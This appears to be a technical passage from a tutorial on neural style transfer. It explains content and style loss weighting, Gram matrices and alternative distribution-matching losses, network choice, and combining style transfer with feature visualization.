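
The content and style losses have different scales, so a ratio of 0.001 does not make style a thousand times as important as content. For a 512 by 512 image, conv4_2 has 512 channels of 64 by 64 positions, and the content loss sums the errors over all 2.1 million activations. The style loss is closer to an average. Doubling an image's width and height therefore roughly quadruples the content loss but leaves the style loss about the same, so a ratio chosen on a small preview gives more weight to content at full size.

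Ratios are also hard to compare between programs because the losses are normalised differently. *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (Luan, Paris and colleagues, 2017), for example, averages the content loss over activations and does not divide the style loss by *M*ₗ². Reusing a paper's ratio therefore requires using its normalisation too.

### The original settings

Gatys and colleagues used the convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-19 and left out the fully connected ones. They rescaled the network's weights so that each channel's average activation over many images and positions was 1. This does not change the network's output, because multiplying a ReLU channel by a positive number and dividing the next layer's corresponding weights by the same number cancel out. They also replaced max-pooling with average pooling, which gave slightly more appealing images.

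The content loss used conv4_2. The style loss used conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, each with a weight *w*ₗ of 1/5. The earlier texture experiments had shown that using one layer at each scale instead of every layer cut the number of matched statistics from about 852,000 to 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality.

Gatys and colleagues optimised the image with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and choose its steps. They used no separate image prior, but they suggest that the style statistics from the lower layers act as one. Later versions often add an explicit prior. *Style Transfer* (Zhang and Tang, 2025), a survey of a decade of methods, includes a total variation term in the standard loss.

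For their main examples, Gatys and colleagues rendered one photograph, of a riverfront in Tübingen, Germany, in the styles of five artworks. The content-to-style ratios differ between the 2015 preprint by Gatys and colleagues and the 2016 paper:

| Style image | *α*/*β* in 2015 | *α*/*β* in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, *The Shipwreck of the Minotaur* | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Van Gogh, *The Starry Night* | 1 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
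| Munch, *The Scream* | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Picasso, *Femme nue assise* | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kandinsky, *Composition VII* | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 2016 ratios vary by a factor of ten even though the photograph, network and layers stay the same. They are aesthetic choices for particular pairs of images, and a new pair will usually need some trial and error.

The images were about 512 by 512 pixels, and making one could take up to an hour on an Nvidia K40 graphics processor. The number of pixels to optimise and the number of activations to compute both grow in proportion to the image's area. By 2017, Luan and colleagues needed three to five minutes for a more elaborate optimisation on a newer processor. Networks trained to apply a style in one pass have since reduced the time to milliseconds.

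### Changing the ratio, the layers and the start image

At a ratio of 10⁻⁴, the result in the 2016 paper looked like a texture made from the painting, with hardly any of the photograph visible. At 10⁻¹, the photograph was clear but had little of the painting's style. The images changed smoothly between these extremes.

The content layer affects how the two pictures combine. Gatys and colleagues transferred the style of Lyonel Feininger's painting *Jesuiten III* to a photograph twice, with the content loss in conv2_2 and then in conv4_2, keeping the ratio at 10⁻³. With conv2_2, the image kept so much of the photograph's fine structure that the painting's texture seemed blended over it. With conv4_2, the photograph's edges and colours changed to suit the painting. If an image looks like a photograph with a filter on top, moving the content loss to a deeper layer may work better than lowering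 the ratio.

The style layers control the size of the structures taken from the painting. With conv1_1 alone, the program matches only colours and very small patterns. Each additional block adds larger and more complex structures, and the result looks smoother and more continuous. Using all five layers usually produced the most appealing images.

The start image matters less in style transfer than in feature visualization, where it can determine which of several patterns appears. Starting from the photograph or the painting instead of noise biased the result somewhat towards that picture's layout, but did not change it much, probably because the content loss constrains every position in the image, while a single activation constrains only a small part of it. The advantage of noise is that each new sample gives a slightly different picture, while a fixed start image leads to essentially the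 same one each time.

### Why the separation is only partial

Usually no image matches both targets exactly, so the optimisation can only find a compromise. Matching the style requires certain combinations of channels to be active together, and matching the content may require different combinations at the same positions.

Part of the difficulty is that "style" has no agreed definition. Gatys and colleagues mention brush strokes, colours, dominant shapes, composition and even the choice of subject. They point out that one cannot paint a scene in the style of *The Starry Night* without something resembling its stars. An algorithm that removed every trace of the painting's objects would also remove some of what people recognise as its style.

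The Gram matrix discards the arrangement of a scene but keeps a lot of information about the objects in it. In the texture paper, Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7 percent of images, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. This makes sense because a channel that detects dogs' faces will have a large diagonal entry no matter where the dog is in the image.

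Some information about position also remains. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom-left corner of a source texture reappeared there in the synthesised versions. They traced this to channels that respond only along the image's borders, probably because VGG-19 pads its grids with zeros. The Gram matrix discards the coordinates of each activation, but a channel can still record that something lies near an edge.

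The content activations also contain some information about appearance. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's activations. It could recover colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the final class probabilities. A content loss in a deep layer therefore penalises some changes of colour, although colour is often part of the style.

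*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) notes that the content representation also reflects the categories and biases of the pretrained classifier, and describes it as more semantic than geometric. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) adds that an algorithm could in principle replace an object with another of the same class and still satisfy this definition of content. Such a substitution seems unlikely at conv4_2, where the loss compares activations on a fairly fine grid. It would be more likely in the fully connected layers, where Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions changed the number and position of the flamingos.

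Gram matrices also do not group textures as people do. de Paolis and colleagues computed them for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes with labels such as "striped" and "blotchy". For each of 12 networks, they then used an algorithm to group the images into 47 clusters with similar Gram matrices. Knowing an image's cluster supplied at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its class. This tests similarity between different images, so it does not show that matching one image's Gram matrix produces a poor copy. For example, black-and-white stripes and red-and-green stripes belong to the same class but should have quite different Gram matrices.

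### What failures look like

If the style weight is too high, faces, buildings and other objects dissolve into the painting's texture. Raising *α*/*β* restores them but weakens the stylisation. If the result instead looks like a photograph with only a hint of the painting, lowering the ratio or using a deeper content layer strengthens the style.

The Gram matrix retains information about objects in the style image, so parts of them can appear in the result. *CLeaR* (2026) calls this content leakage and reports that it still often affects current methods. Suppressing the unwanted content more strongly can also weaken the style.

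*Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) describes ground textures in the sky as a common failure. Luan and colleagues attribute such spillovers to computing one Gram matrix for the entire image. If buildings fill half the style image but only a tenth of the photograph, matching the Gram matrix requires much more building texture than the photograph's buildings can hold, and some of it ends up in the sky. Luan and colleagues divide both pictures into labelled regions and compute a separate Gram matrix for each label, so that the program compares sky only with sky.

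The original method therefore suits some paintings better than others. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) found that it generally worked very well for repetitive styles. For these styles, it matters little where each part of the painting's texture appears in the new image.

*Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) reports that brightness and contrast could vary widely across a synthesised texture, especially in larger outputs. Careful tuning for each image helped but could still leave faint ghosting. Brightness and contrast vary because different activations can have the same Gram matrix. For example, a channel with activations (1, 1) and one with (√2, 0) both have a diagonal entry of 2, although only the first is uniform.

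Small errors that would pass for brushwork in a painting become obvious when both pictures are photographs. Gatys and colleagues transferred the style of a night view of New York to a daytime photograph of London, starting from the London picture with a content-to-style weight ratio of 10⁻². The result had many of the right colours and lights but did not look fully photographic. They also noticed low-level noise that resembled the network's filters. Luan and colleagues report that straight edges become wiggly and regular textures wavy.

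To reduce distortions, Luan and colleagues penalise any change that is not a locally affine transformation of colour, in which each new colour value within a small patch is a weighted sum of the old red, green and blue values plus a constant. An edge lies in the same place in all three colour channels, so such a transformation can recolour the edge but cannot move it. Too small a penalty leaves the distortions, while too large a one prevents some of the style from transferring.

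In a study with eight scenes and about 40 responses per question, people rated the original method's images as not photorealistic. They rated Luan and colleagues' images as photorealistic, though less so than those from a simpler method that matches the overall distribution of colours. A second study compared Luan and colleagues' method with three that adjust colours globally, and people chose its result as closest to the reference style more than 80 percent of the time. These participants did not see the original photograph, so their choices don't measure how well the method preserved its content.

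### How people judge the results

The original algorithm still compares well with newer ones when people judge the style. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) applied 12 methods, including ChatGPT and several recent style transfer systems, to every combination of 12 style images and 6 photographs, which gave 864 results. After quality checks, 34,608 votes remained from 264 people, who compared two results at a time for content, style and overall success.

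The method of Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had the highest average score for overall success, but its scores varied widely between pairs of pictures. It was strong on style and weaker on content. A 2025 method called USO had the highest score for content but some of the lowest for style and overall success. When one result was better on content and the other on style, people preferred the one with the better style 80.3 percent of the time. The question probably encouraged this, because people were asked for the best combination of the two pictures rather than the most attractive or useful image.

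The conflict between content and style depended heavily on the painting. For abstract styles, methods that reproduced the style well tended to distort the photograph, but for some other styles, methods that did better on style also did better on content. The weight ratio therefore matters most when the painting's shapes are incompatible with those in the photograph.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the Gram-matrix style loss predicts how people rank images for style. The average correlation between the loss and the rankings was only 0.04 within the 72 images made by each method, and 0.23 within the 144 images made from each photograph. These correlations may be low partly because each group mixes 12 style images, and Gram losses for different paintings may not be on the same scale. Lowering the loss for a given photograph and painting may still improve the style, but the loss poorly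 predicts which finished images people will prefer.

The activations themselves contain much more of the relevant information. Deng and colleagues trained a small predictor on the votes, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel in several layers of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-19. Its predictions for style correlated with people's rankings at 0.71 for methods left out of training and 0.70 for style images left out.

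## Choosing the style statistics and the network

Gatys and colleagues measured style with Gram matrices of VGG-19 activations, but style transfer requires neither Gram matrices nor VGG-19. Several other statistics also do not depend on position, and some can distinguish textures that have the same Gram matrix. Other networks can be used too, although for years most of them gave much worse results than VGG.

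### What the Gram matrix compares

At each position in a layer, the activations of all the channels form a vector. Let *f*ₖ be the vector at position *k* in the new image, and *s*ₖ the one at position *k* in the style image. Since *G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ, its square is a sum over pairs of positions *k* and *m*:

*G*ᵢⱼ² = Σₖₘ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ᵢₘ × *F*ⱼₖ*F*ⱼₘ.

Adding this up over all channels *i* and *j* turns each half of the product into the inner product *f*ₖ · *f*ₘ. The other terms work the same way, so

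Σᵢⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *A*ᵢⱼ)² = Σₖₘ (*f*ₖ · *f*ₘ)² + Σₖₘ (*s*ₖ · *s*ₘ)² − 2 Σₖₘ (*f*ₖ · *s*ₘ)².

In the earlier example with two channels and three positions, making channel 1 uniform gave a squared difference of 12. The expansion also gives 141 + 133 − 2 × 131 = 12.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, recognised this as a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how much two sets of samples differ. It relies on a kernel *κ*(*u*, *v*), a function that scores how similar two samples are:

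MMD² = mean of *κ*(*f*ₖ, *f*ₘ) + mean of *κ*(*s*ₖ, *s*ₘ) − 2 × mean of *κ*(*f*ₖ, *s*ₘ).

With the quadratic kernel *κ*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*)², a layer's style loss *E*ₗ equals MMD²/(4*N*ₗ²). It therefore compares two distributions of activation vectors, with each position as one sample.

Other kernels compare other aspects of the distributions. With the linear kernel *u* · *v*, the MMD depends only on the mean activation of each channel. Li and colleagues tried linear, quadratic and Gaussian kernels and judged the results by eye. All three transferred style reasonably well, but in deep layers the linear kernel produced thick strokes and the quadratic kernel finer textures. Risser and colleagues found that Gram matrices generally gave better textures than means, so means may be enough only when a content loss supplies the structure.

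### What the Gram matrix misses

Different activations can have the same Gram matrix. For example, a channel's Gram value is 4 for both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0). Sorting both lists and comparing them rank by rank distinguishes them. The sorted lists are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and their mean squared difference is 1.

For a single channel, the Gram value divided by the number of positions equals *μ*² + *σ*², where *μ* is the mean activation and *σ* the standard deviation. In the example, this is 1 + 0 for the first list and 0.25 + 0.75 for the second. A lower mean can offset a larger spread, leaving the Gram value unchanged. Correlations between channels do not prevent this. In numerical tests with 1 to 16 channels, and with 32 and 64, Risser and colleagues could always change the variances without changing the Gram matrix.

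The Gram matrix is also the same if every activation changes sign. Huang and Gupta (2020), in *Style is a Distribution of Features*, suggest that this is a major reason why the original method works much worse on VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which centres each channel's activations near zero. They got good results on that network with a loss that depends on sign, which supports their explanation. The problem can arise only if the program reads the activations before the ReLU, because no activation is negative afterwards.

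### Matching means and standard deviations

A simple alternative compares each channel's mean and standard deviation:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ′)² + (*σ*ᵢ − *σ*ᵢ′)²],

where the primes mark the style image. For (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0), the loss is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. A layer with 512 channels needs only 1,024 such numbers, whereas its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, used these statistics to avoid optimising each image. Their operation, AdaIN, directly changes the photograph's activations *x* in each channel to give them the mean and standard deviation of the style image's activations *y*:

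AdaIN(*x*, *y*) = *σ*(*y*) (*x* − *μ*(*x*))/*σ*(*x*) + *μ*(*y*).

For example, a photograph's channel (1, 3, 1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the painting's channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the result is (3, 7, 3, 7). The high and low activations stay in the same places, which preserves the layout.

A second network, the decoder, then converts the new activations into an image. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings, after which it could handle styles it had never seen. A 512 by 512 image took about 0.1 seconds, including the analysis of the style image, compared with 47 seconds for 500 steps of the original method. The style loss was about the same as after 50 to 100 of those steps, and some images looked slightly worse. The user can also adjust the strength of the style without new optimisation, by decoding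 a weighted average of the original and changed activations.

The same idea works on colours. *Neural Artistic Style and Color Transfer Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a linear transformation that changes the style image's pixel colours so that their mean and covariance match the photograph's. Applying it before style transfer keeps the photograph's colours while transferring the brushwork.

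Different distributions of activations can have the same mean and standard deviation. The activations (0, 3, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 4, 7) have the same mean, standard deviation and Gram value, but differ by 1 at every rank. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) adds higher moments, which are averages of higher powers of the deviations from the mean. The third moment is −6 for the first list and 6 for the second.

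### Matching whole distributions

A histogram loss compares all the activations in a channel. Comparing the histograms directly gives almost no gradient, because a slight change usually leaves an activation in the same bin. Risser and colleagues therefore remap the new image's activations *O* so that their histogram matches the style image's, and use the remapped values *R*(*O*) as a fixed target:

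*L*_histogram = Σₗ *γ*ₗ‖*O*ₗ − *R*(*O*ₗ)‖².

Here *γ*ₗ is the layer's weight. On its own, the histogram loss kept brightness more stable but could break up small structures, so they added it to the Gram loss. Their full method needed about 700 steps, while the Gram method was sometimes still unstable after 1,000. But their method also built up the image from coarse to fine, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the histogram loss.

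Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, object that histogram losses require careful choices of weight and number of bins. Their alternative uses sorting:

1. Choose a random direction *V* of length 1, with one weight per channel.
2. Compute the inner product of *V* with the activation vector at every position, in both images.
3. Sort the two lists of numbers.
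4. Average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.
5. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

As a formula, the loss for a layer with *M* positions is

*L*_SW = average over *V* of (1/*M*)‖sort(*V* · *f*) − sort(*V* · *s*)‖².

If the sliced Wasserstein loss is zero for every direction, the two distributions are identical. But different distributions can have both the same Gram matrix and the same histograms. Take three channels and four positions, with the vectors (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) in one image and (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the other. In both images, every channel has two ones and two zeros, and any two channels are both one at exactly one position, so the Gram matrices and histograms match. However, the three activations sum to 0, 2, 2 and 2 in the first image and 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the second, so the sliced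 Wasserstein loss is 1/3 along the direction that weights the channels equally.

Heitz and colleagues used as many directions as channels, and their sliced loss took 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation as the Gram loss. Minimising the sliced loss also minimised the Gram loss, but not the other way round. In their examples, the sliced-loss textures were evenly sharp and consistent across image sizes, while the Gram textures varied in contrast. The researchers did not have people rate the images.

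Even a complete match of the distributions does not capture how activations are arranged in the image, so it cannot reliably reproduce a checkerboard. For such patterns, Heitz and colleagues give each activation vector a number that marks its place in the repeating pattern. The sorting step then compares only positions with the same number, but the user has to supply the numbers. *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss* (2022) instead adds a second sliced loss for the columns of each channel, so the total loss depends on vertical structure.

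Sorting can also replace AdaIN's formula. In *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) replace the largest activation in each of the photograph's channels with the largest in the style image's corresponding channel, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the photograph's channel is (5, 1, 3) and the style image's is (10, 20, 0), the result is (20, 0, 10).

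This sort-matching takes about three times as long as AdaIN at a typical size, but AdaIN accounts for only about 0.004 percent of the whole model's computation. In a study with 26 people and 3,120 votes, Zhang and colleagues' method received more votes than AdaIN, histogram matching, Kalischek and colleagues' method or the original algorithm. Its weakness is that it also copies the style image's zeros. If a channel is (0, 0, 0, 8) in the style image and (1, 2, 3, 4) in the photograph, the result is (0, 0, 0, 8), and the differences between the photograph's first three positions disappear.

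The table shows which methods can distinguish three pairs of activation patterns. In the last pair, two channels are active at the same position in one pattern and at different positions in the other. *N* is the number of channels and *M* the number of positions.

| Method | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 4, 7) | Same or different positions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
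| Gram matrix | No | No | Yes | *MN*² multiplications |
| Mean and standard deviation | Yes | No | No | A few operations per activation |
| Gram matrix and histograms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gram cost plus remapping each channel |
| Sort-matching | Yes | Yes | No | One sort per channel and image |
| Sliced Wasserstein | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7 to 2.8 times the Gram loss |

A more complete match between style distributions does not always improve style transfer. Huang and Gupta trained a small network at each layer to estimate the full Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto another. In a survey of 47 people covering five pairs of pictures, their method got 37 percent of 160 votes, against 19 percent for the original method and 14 percent for AdaIN. But when their method used all five style layers, it could nearly rebuild the painting's overall layout. For some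 pairs, they had to use only the first three or four layers to keep the painting's objects out of the result.

Another approach matches patches instead of global statistics. In *Fast Patch-based Style Transfer of Arbitrary Style*, Chen and Schmidt (2016) replace each small patch of the photograph's activations with the most similar patch from the style image, then look for an image with those activations. Their method produced almost the same picture from forty random starts, while the Gram method ended at several different local optima. This consistency helps with video. However, Huang and Belongie found that the method can fail when most of the photograph's patches match a few unrepresentative patches of the style image.

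### Why VGG worked better than newer networks

Almost all early style transfer used VGG, although newer networks classify images more accurately. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists three possible explanations. VGG is large and might retain information that other networks discard. Other networks might shrink their grids too aggressively and lose spatial detail, or their gradients might contain checkerboard patterns that make the image harder to optimise.

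Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, proposed a fourth explanation, residual connections. In a ResNet, a residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Removing these connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights drastically improved its style transfer. Making the network more like VGG in other ways, with smaller filters and max-pooling between stages, helped a little more. When the researchers added residual connections to this VGG-like network, it produced the worst results of all.

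These experiments suggest that size and downsampling are not the main causes, because adding or removing the residual connections changed the results while depth and downsampling stayed much the same. The ResNet also retained enough information in a middle layer to reconstruct photographs fairly well. Gradient artefacts probably contribute, since *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* obtained good style transfer from GoogLeNet by switching from pixels to scaled Fourier coefficients, with the same network and losses. GoogLeNet has no residual connections, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

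Wang and colleagues argue that residual connections harm style transfer by creating sharp peaks in the activations. The input to a standard ResNet block has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. If a channel's activation is large, adding any positive value makes it larger, and only a large negative value can cancel it. They found that peaks grew with depth, and that when the network reduced a peak in one channel, larger ones appeared in others.

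Peaks matter because the style loss squares the differences between Gram entries. A 1 percent error in an entry of 10,000 adds 10,000 to the sum, while missing an entry of 50 completely adds only 2,500. The optimisation therefore concentrates on a few strong patterns and neglects the rest of the style.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence against residual connections. Wang and colleagues measured peaks by converting the activations to probabilities with softmax and calculating their entropy, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. The activations (10, 0, 0, 0) score about 0.001 and (0.1, 0, 0, 0) score over 0.99, although both have a single active position. The measure therefore depends on the size of the activations as well as how evenly they are distributed.

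### Making other networks work

Wang and colleagues' remedy is activation smoothing. Before calculating either loss, they apply softmax to all the activations in a layer, across channels and positions together, without changing the network. They also tried moving the residual connection within each block, but this cut a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76 to 62 percent.

In their user study, people chose which of two results looked more like the style image:

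| Comparison between trained networks | Preferred the smoothed version |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, smoothed or not | 83% |
| Wide ResNet, smoothed or not | 68% |
| Inception-v3, smoothed or not | 65% |
| VGG-19, smoothed or not | 52% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 or ordinary VGG-19 | 67% |

Smoothing clearly helped the newer networks and made no significant difference to VGG. However, the question concerned only style, so a method could be preferred because it preserved less of the photograph. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) has since extended the technique for ResNets.

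The reason smoothing works is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked. A factor of 0.1 leaves the proportions between activations unchanged, but divides the content loss by 100 and the Gram style loss by 10,000. Part of smoothing's benefit may therefore come from changing the balance between the two losses. A fair test would have to retune that balance for each network.

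Adversarially trained networks are another option. Wang and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Reiichiro Nakano in which adversarial training considerably improved a ResNet's style transfer. One possible explanation is that VGG transfers style well because its features are unusually robust. Wang and colleagues reply that VGG also works with random weights, so its advantage must come from its architecture rather than from what it learned. Their argument does not rule out adversarial training as a way to improve a ResNet.

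### How much the trained weights matter

The content and style losses can produce recognisable style transfer even when the network has learned nothing about objects or textures. Wang and colleagues showed this using a VGG-19 with purely random weights. Kun He and colleagues had earlier used random weights too, but for each layer they kept whichever of several random sets best reconstructed an image. That selection gave their network some information about images, which Wang and colleagues' network did not have.

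In *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, Du (2020) varied the network more radically, for example by shuffling the trained weights, restricting every weight to +0.1 or −0.1, or removing the pooling and ReLU operations. Wang and colleagues cite this work too as evidence that a random VGG gives results comparable to a trained one.

Random weights probably work because even a random filter responds differently to different local patterns. Matching the responses of hundreds of such filters restricts the new image to similar patterns, regardless of what each filter represents.

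But the evidence does not show that training is irrelevant, because Wang and colleagues' user study never compared trained networks with random ones. They also started the optimisation from the photograph, which makes the content much easier to preserve. They note that the content loss can become negligible with this start, and that Du removed it. A random network might do worse if it had to reconstruct the scene from noise.

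### A guide to choosing

For a single picture, the Gram loss in VGG-19 is still a sensible default. It did best overall in Deng and colleagues' comparison, and it has few settings to adjust. The alternatives are useful for particular needs or problems:

| Situation | What to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Many images, or a new style every time | AdaIN | Slightly lower quality on some images |
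| AdaIN misses some of the style's colours or contrasts | Sort-matching | Can erase detail where the style image's activations are mostly zero |
| Brightness or contrast drifts across a large texture | Sliced Wasserstein loss | About twice the cost of the Gram loss |
| A regular pattern loses its arrangement | Sliced Wasserstein loss with position marks | The user must supply the pattern's period |
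| Objects from the painting appear in the result | Fewer deep style layers | Loses the style's larger structures |
| The photograph's colours should stay | Match the style image's colours to the photograph first | Loses the painting's palette |
| Video flickers from frame to frame | Patch matching | May use only a few of the painting's patches |
| The network is a ResNet | Activation smoothing, with the loss weights retuned | Changes what the losses measure |
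| Checkerboard patterns in GoogLeNet or a similar network | Fourier parameterisation and random transformations | More settings to choose |

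## Combining the activation and style objectives

Feature visualization and style transfer both adjust an image using gradients computed through a fixed network, so a program can optimise one image for both objectives at once. In *Sensory Optimization*, Owain Evans (2019) proposed this combination and named a broader class of processes "sensory optimization". In these processes, small successive changes to an image or object cause a chosen pattern of activation in a visual recognition system, which may be a neural network or a person's visual system.

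The result must also be both a superstimulus and a transcription. A superstimulus activates some of the system's features more strongly than the training images do, and a transcription differs from the training images in style or physical medium. Feature visualization aims only for a superstimulus, since its images have the same format as the training photographs. Style transfer aims only for a transcription, since its losses do not reward activations higher than those the photograph produces.

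### Running the two methods in sequence

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to run one after the other. Evans made two images by feature visualization and a third with DeepDream, then used each as the content image for ordinary style transfer in VGG. This requires no new code, and a researcher can apply any number of styles to the same visualization.

The second stage can undo some of the first, because the content loss penalises an activation for being above its target as much as for being below it. If a visualization gives a unit an activation of 12 and restyling lowers it to 7, style transfer pushes it back up only to the extent that the content loss depends on that unit. The restyled image may therefore no longer be a superstimulus. A researcher would have to run it through the original network again to compare the unit's activation with its activations on photographs. Evans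 presented the images without such measurements.

### The joint objective

In the joint version, the DeepDream and style transfer objectives both act on the image at every step. Evans illustrated this with a diagram and a picture called "A Starry Night in Fargo", but gave no formula. A reconstruction in the notation of style transfer is

*L*_joint = *αL*_content + *βL*_style − *γa*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the chosen activation and *γ* its weight. The activation has a minus sign because the program minimises the total. For DeepDream, *a*(*x*) is the sum of a layer's squared activations.

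Several earlier methods are special cases of the combined objective. It reduces to ordinary style transfer when *γ* = 0 and to feature visualization when *α* = *β* = 0. When only *β* = 0, it is close to feature accentuation. When only *α* = 0, the photograph is no longer part of the objective, so the optimization searches for an image that activates the unit and has the painting's textures.

A toy case with one variable shows how the content and activation terms reach a compromise. Let *x* now be a unit's activation, and suppose the photograph gives it a value of 1. With a content weight *b* and an activation weight *g*, the program minimises

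*b*(*x* − 1)² − *gx*.

The derivative, 2*b*(*x* − 1) − *g*, is zero at *x* = 1 + *g*/(2*b*). With *b* = 1, raising *g* from 1 to 4 moves this value of *x* from 1.5 to 3. Raising *b* to 4 as well returns it to 1.5.

This toy objective always has a minimum, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from 1 and the reward grows only in proportion to *x*. DeepDream squares the activation, which changes the reward to *gx*² and moves the minimum to *x* = *b*/(*b* − *g*). With *b* = 1, the minimum is at *x* = 2 for *g* = 0.5 and *x* = 10 for *g* = 0.9, and there is no minimum when *g* is 1 or more. In a real run, the limits on pixel values would eventually stop the growth, but by then the photograph would have little influence.

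The same algebra applies to a whole layer. If both terms use the same layer and *g* is less than *b*, then, apart from a constant and a new weight, their sum is a single content loss whose targets are the photograph's activations multiplied by *b*/(*b* − *g*). Minimising this loss pushes the image towards an exaggerated version of the photograph. Neurons that are inactive for the photograph keep a target of zero, so the loss doesn't encourage new activations in that layer. This fits Evans's comparison of DeepDream with caricature. Maximising a particular unit or channel is a better way to add something the photograph lacks.

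### Balancing the terms

As in ordinary style transfer, the length of each term's gradient with respect to the values being optimised is a better guide to its influence than its weight alone. Suppose these lengths are 200 for content, 0.5 for style and 4 for activation. Weights of 0.005, 2 and 0.25 would scale all three to 1, and doubling the activation weight would then make that term's weighted gradient twice as long as either of the others.

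If the run starts from the photograph, the content loss and its gradient are both zero at the first step, whatever the content weight. It is better to measure the gradients after perhaps 50 steps, or to start from noise.

Rescaling every gradient to the same length at every step is risky. In the toy case, at every *x* above 1, the content term would contribute −1 and the activation term +1. The two would cancel, and the result would depend on where the run began. A safer option is to normalise the target once, before the run. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, maximised weighted sums of a network's activations and divided each set of weights by its length, which keeps the scale of the objective consistent across targets.

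Multiplying two objectives instead of adding them can adjust their balance automatically. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimised partly transparent images, which would have become fully opaque if it had maximised the activation *a* alone. It therefore maximised *a*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average opacity. The gradient is (1 − *m*)∇*a* − *a*∇*m*, so the weight on ∇*a* is 0.1 when *m* = 0.9 and 0.8 when *m* = 0.2. A similar product could combine activation and style, but it would still require choosing a scale for the style loss.

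Gradient lengths do not reveal whether the final compromise is a good one. When the image stops changing, the weighted gradients cancel, however long each of them is. It helps to make a style-only image and an activation-only image first, and to record all three terms for these and for the photograph. The combined image can then be compared with them:

| Dominant term | Appearance | Measurements |
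|---|---|---|
| Content | The photograph with a faint texture | Activation and style loss both close to the photograph's |
| Style | The painting's texture with little of the scene | Content loss close to that of the style-only image |
| Activation | A repeated motif or fine noise | Activation close to that of the activation-only image, with high content and style losses |

Another check is to remove one term and repeat the run from the same starting image. If the result barely changes, that term had too little weight to matter.

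A strong activation term can also bring back the high-frequency noise of feature visualization, so random transformations and the Fourier parameterisation remain useful. The style loss may also reduce this noise, since Gatys and colleagues suggested that the lower layers it uses act as an image prior. But that prior favours the fine detail of one painting, including any that resembles noise.

### Letting the medium supply the style

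The style loss is a soft constraint, because the program can produce a poorer style match if that raises the activation enough. A physical medium imposes hard constraints, such as the limits on what someone can cut into a block of wood. Evans suggests replacing the style loss with such constraints and calls this Medium Transfer. The program would search over possible cuts in a woodblock, or arrangements of tiles in a mosaic, for the one whose content activations best match those of the source picture.

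The artist Tom White had already made prints in a similar way for his series Perception Engines. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes a drawing system that can vary only the placement and thickness of strokes and the colour of the ink. Six ImageNet classifiers score each drawing for a class such as "cello" or "tick", and a random search, which uses no gradients, looks for drawings with higher scores. The style comes entirely from what the system can draw, since there is no style image or style loss.

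According to *From Language Games to Drawing Games* (2020), White also adjusted the lighting, viewpoint and hue. Requiring several independently trained networks to recognise the drawing helped avoid images that fool only one of them.

White then made physical prints and photographed them. The photograph of the tick print scored very highly for "tick" in 13 classifiers, seven of which were not used to make the print. In one of those seven, it scored higher than all 50 of ImageNet's validation photographs of ticks. The print therefore has both of Evans's properties, and its effect is not limited to the networks used in the search.

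*Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) suggests a likely reason for such high scores. The classifiers learned to tell photographs apart, so optimising strokes for them emphasises the cues that distinguish a class without making the drawing realistic. A drawing can also omit backgrounds and other details that might favour a different class.

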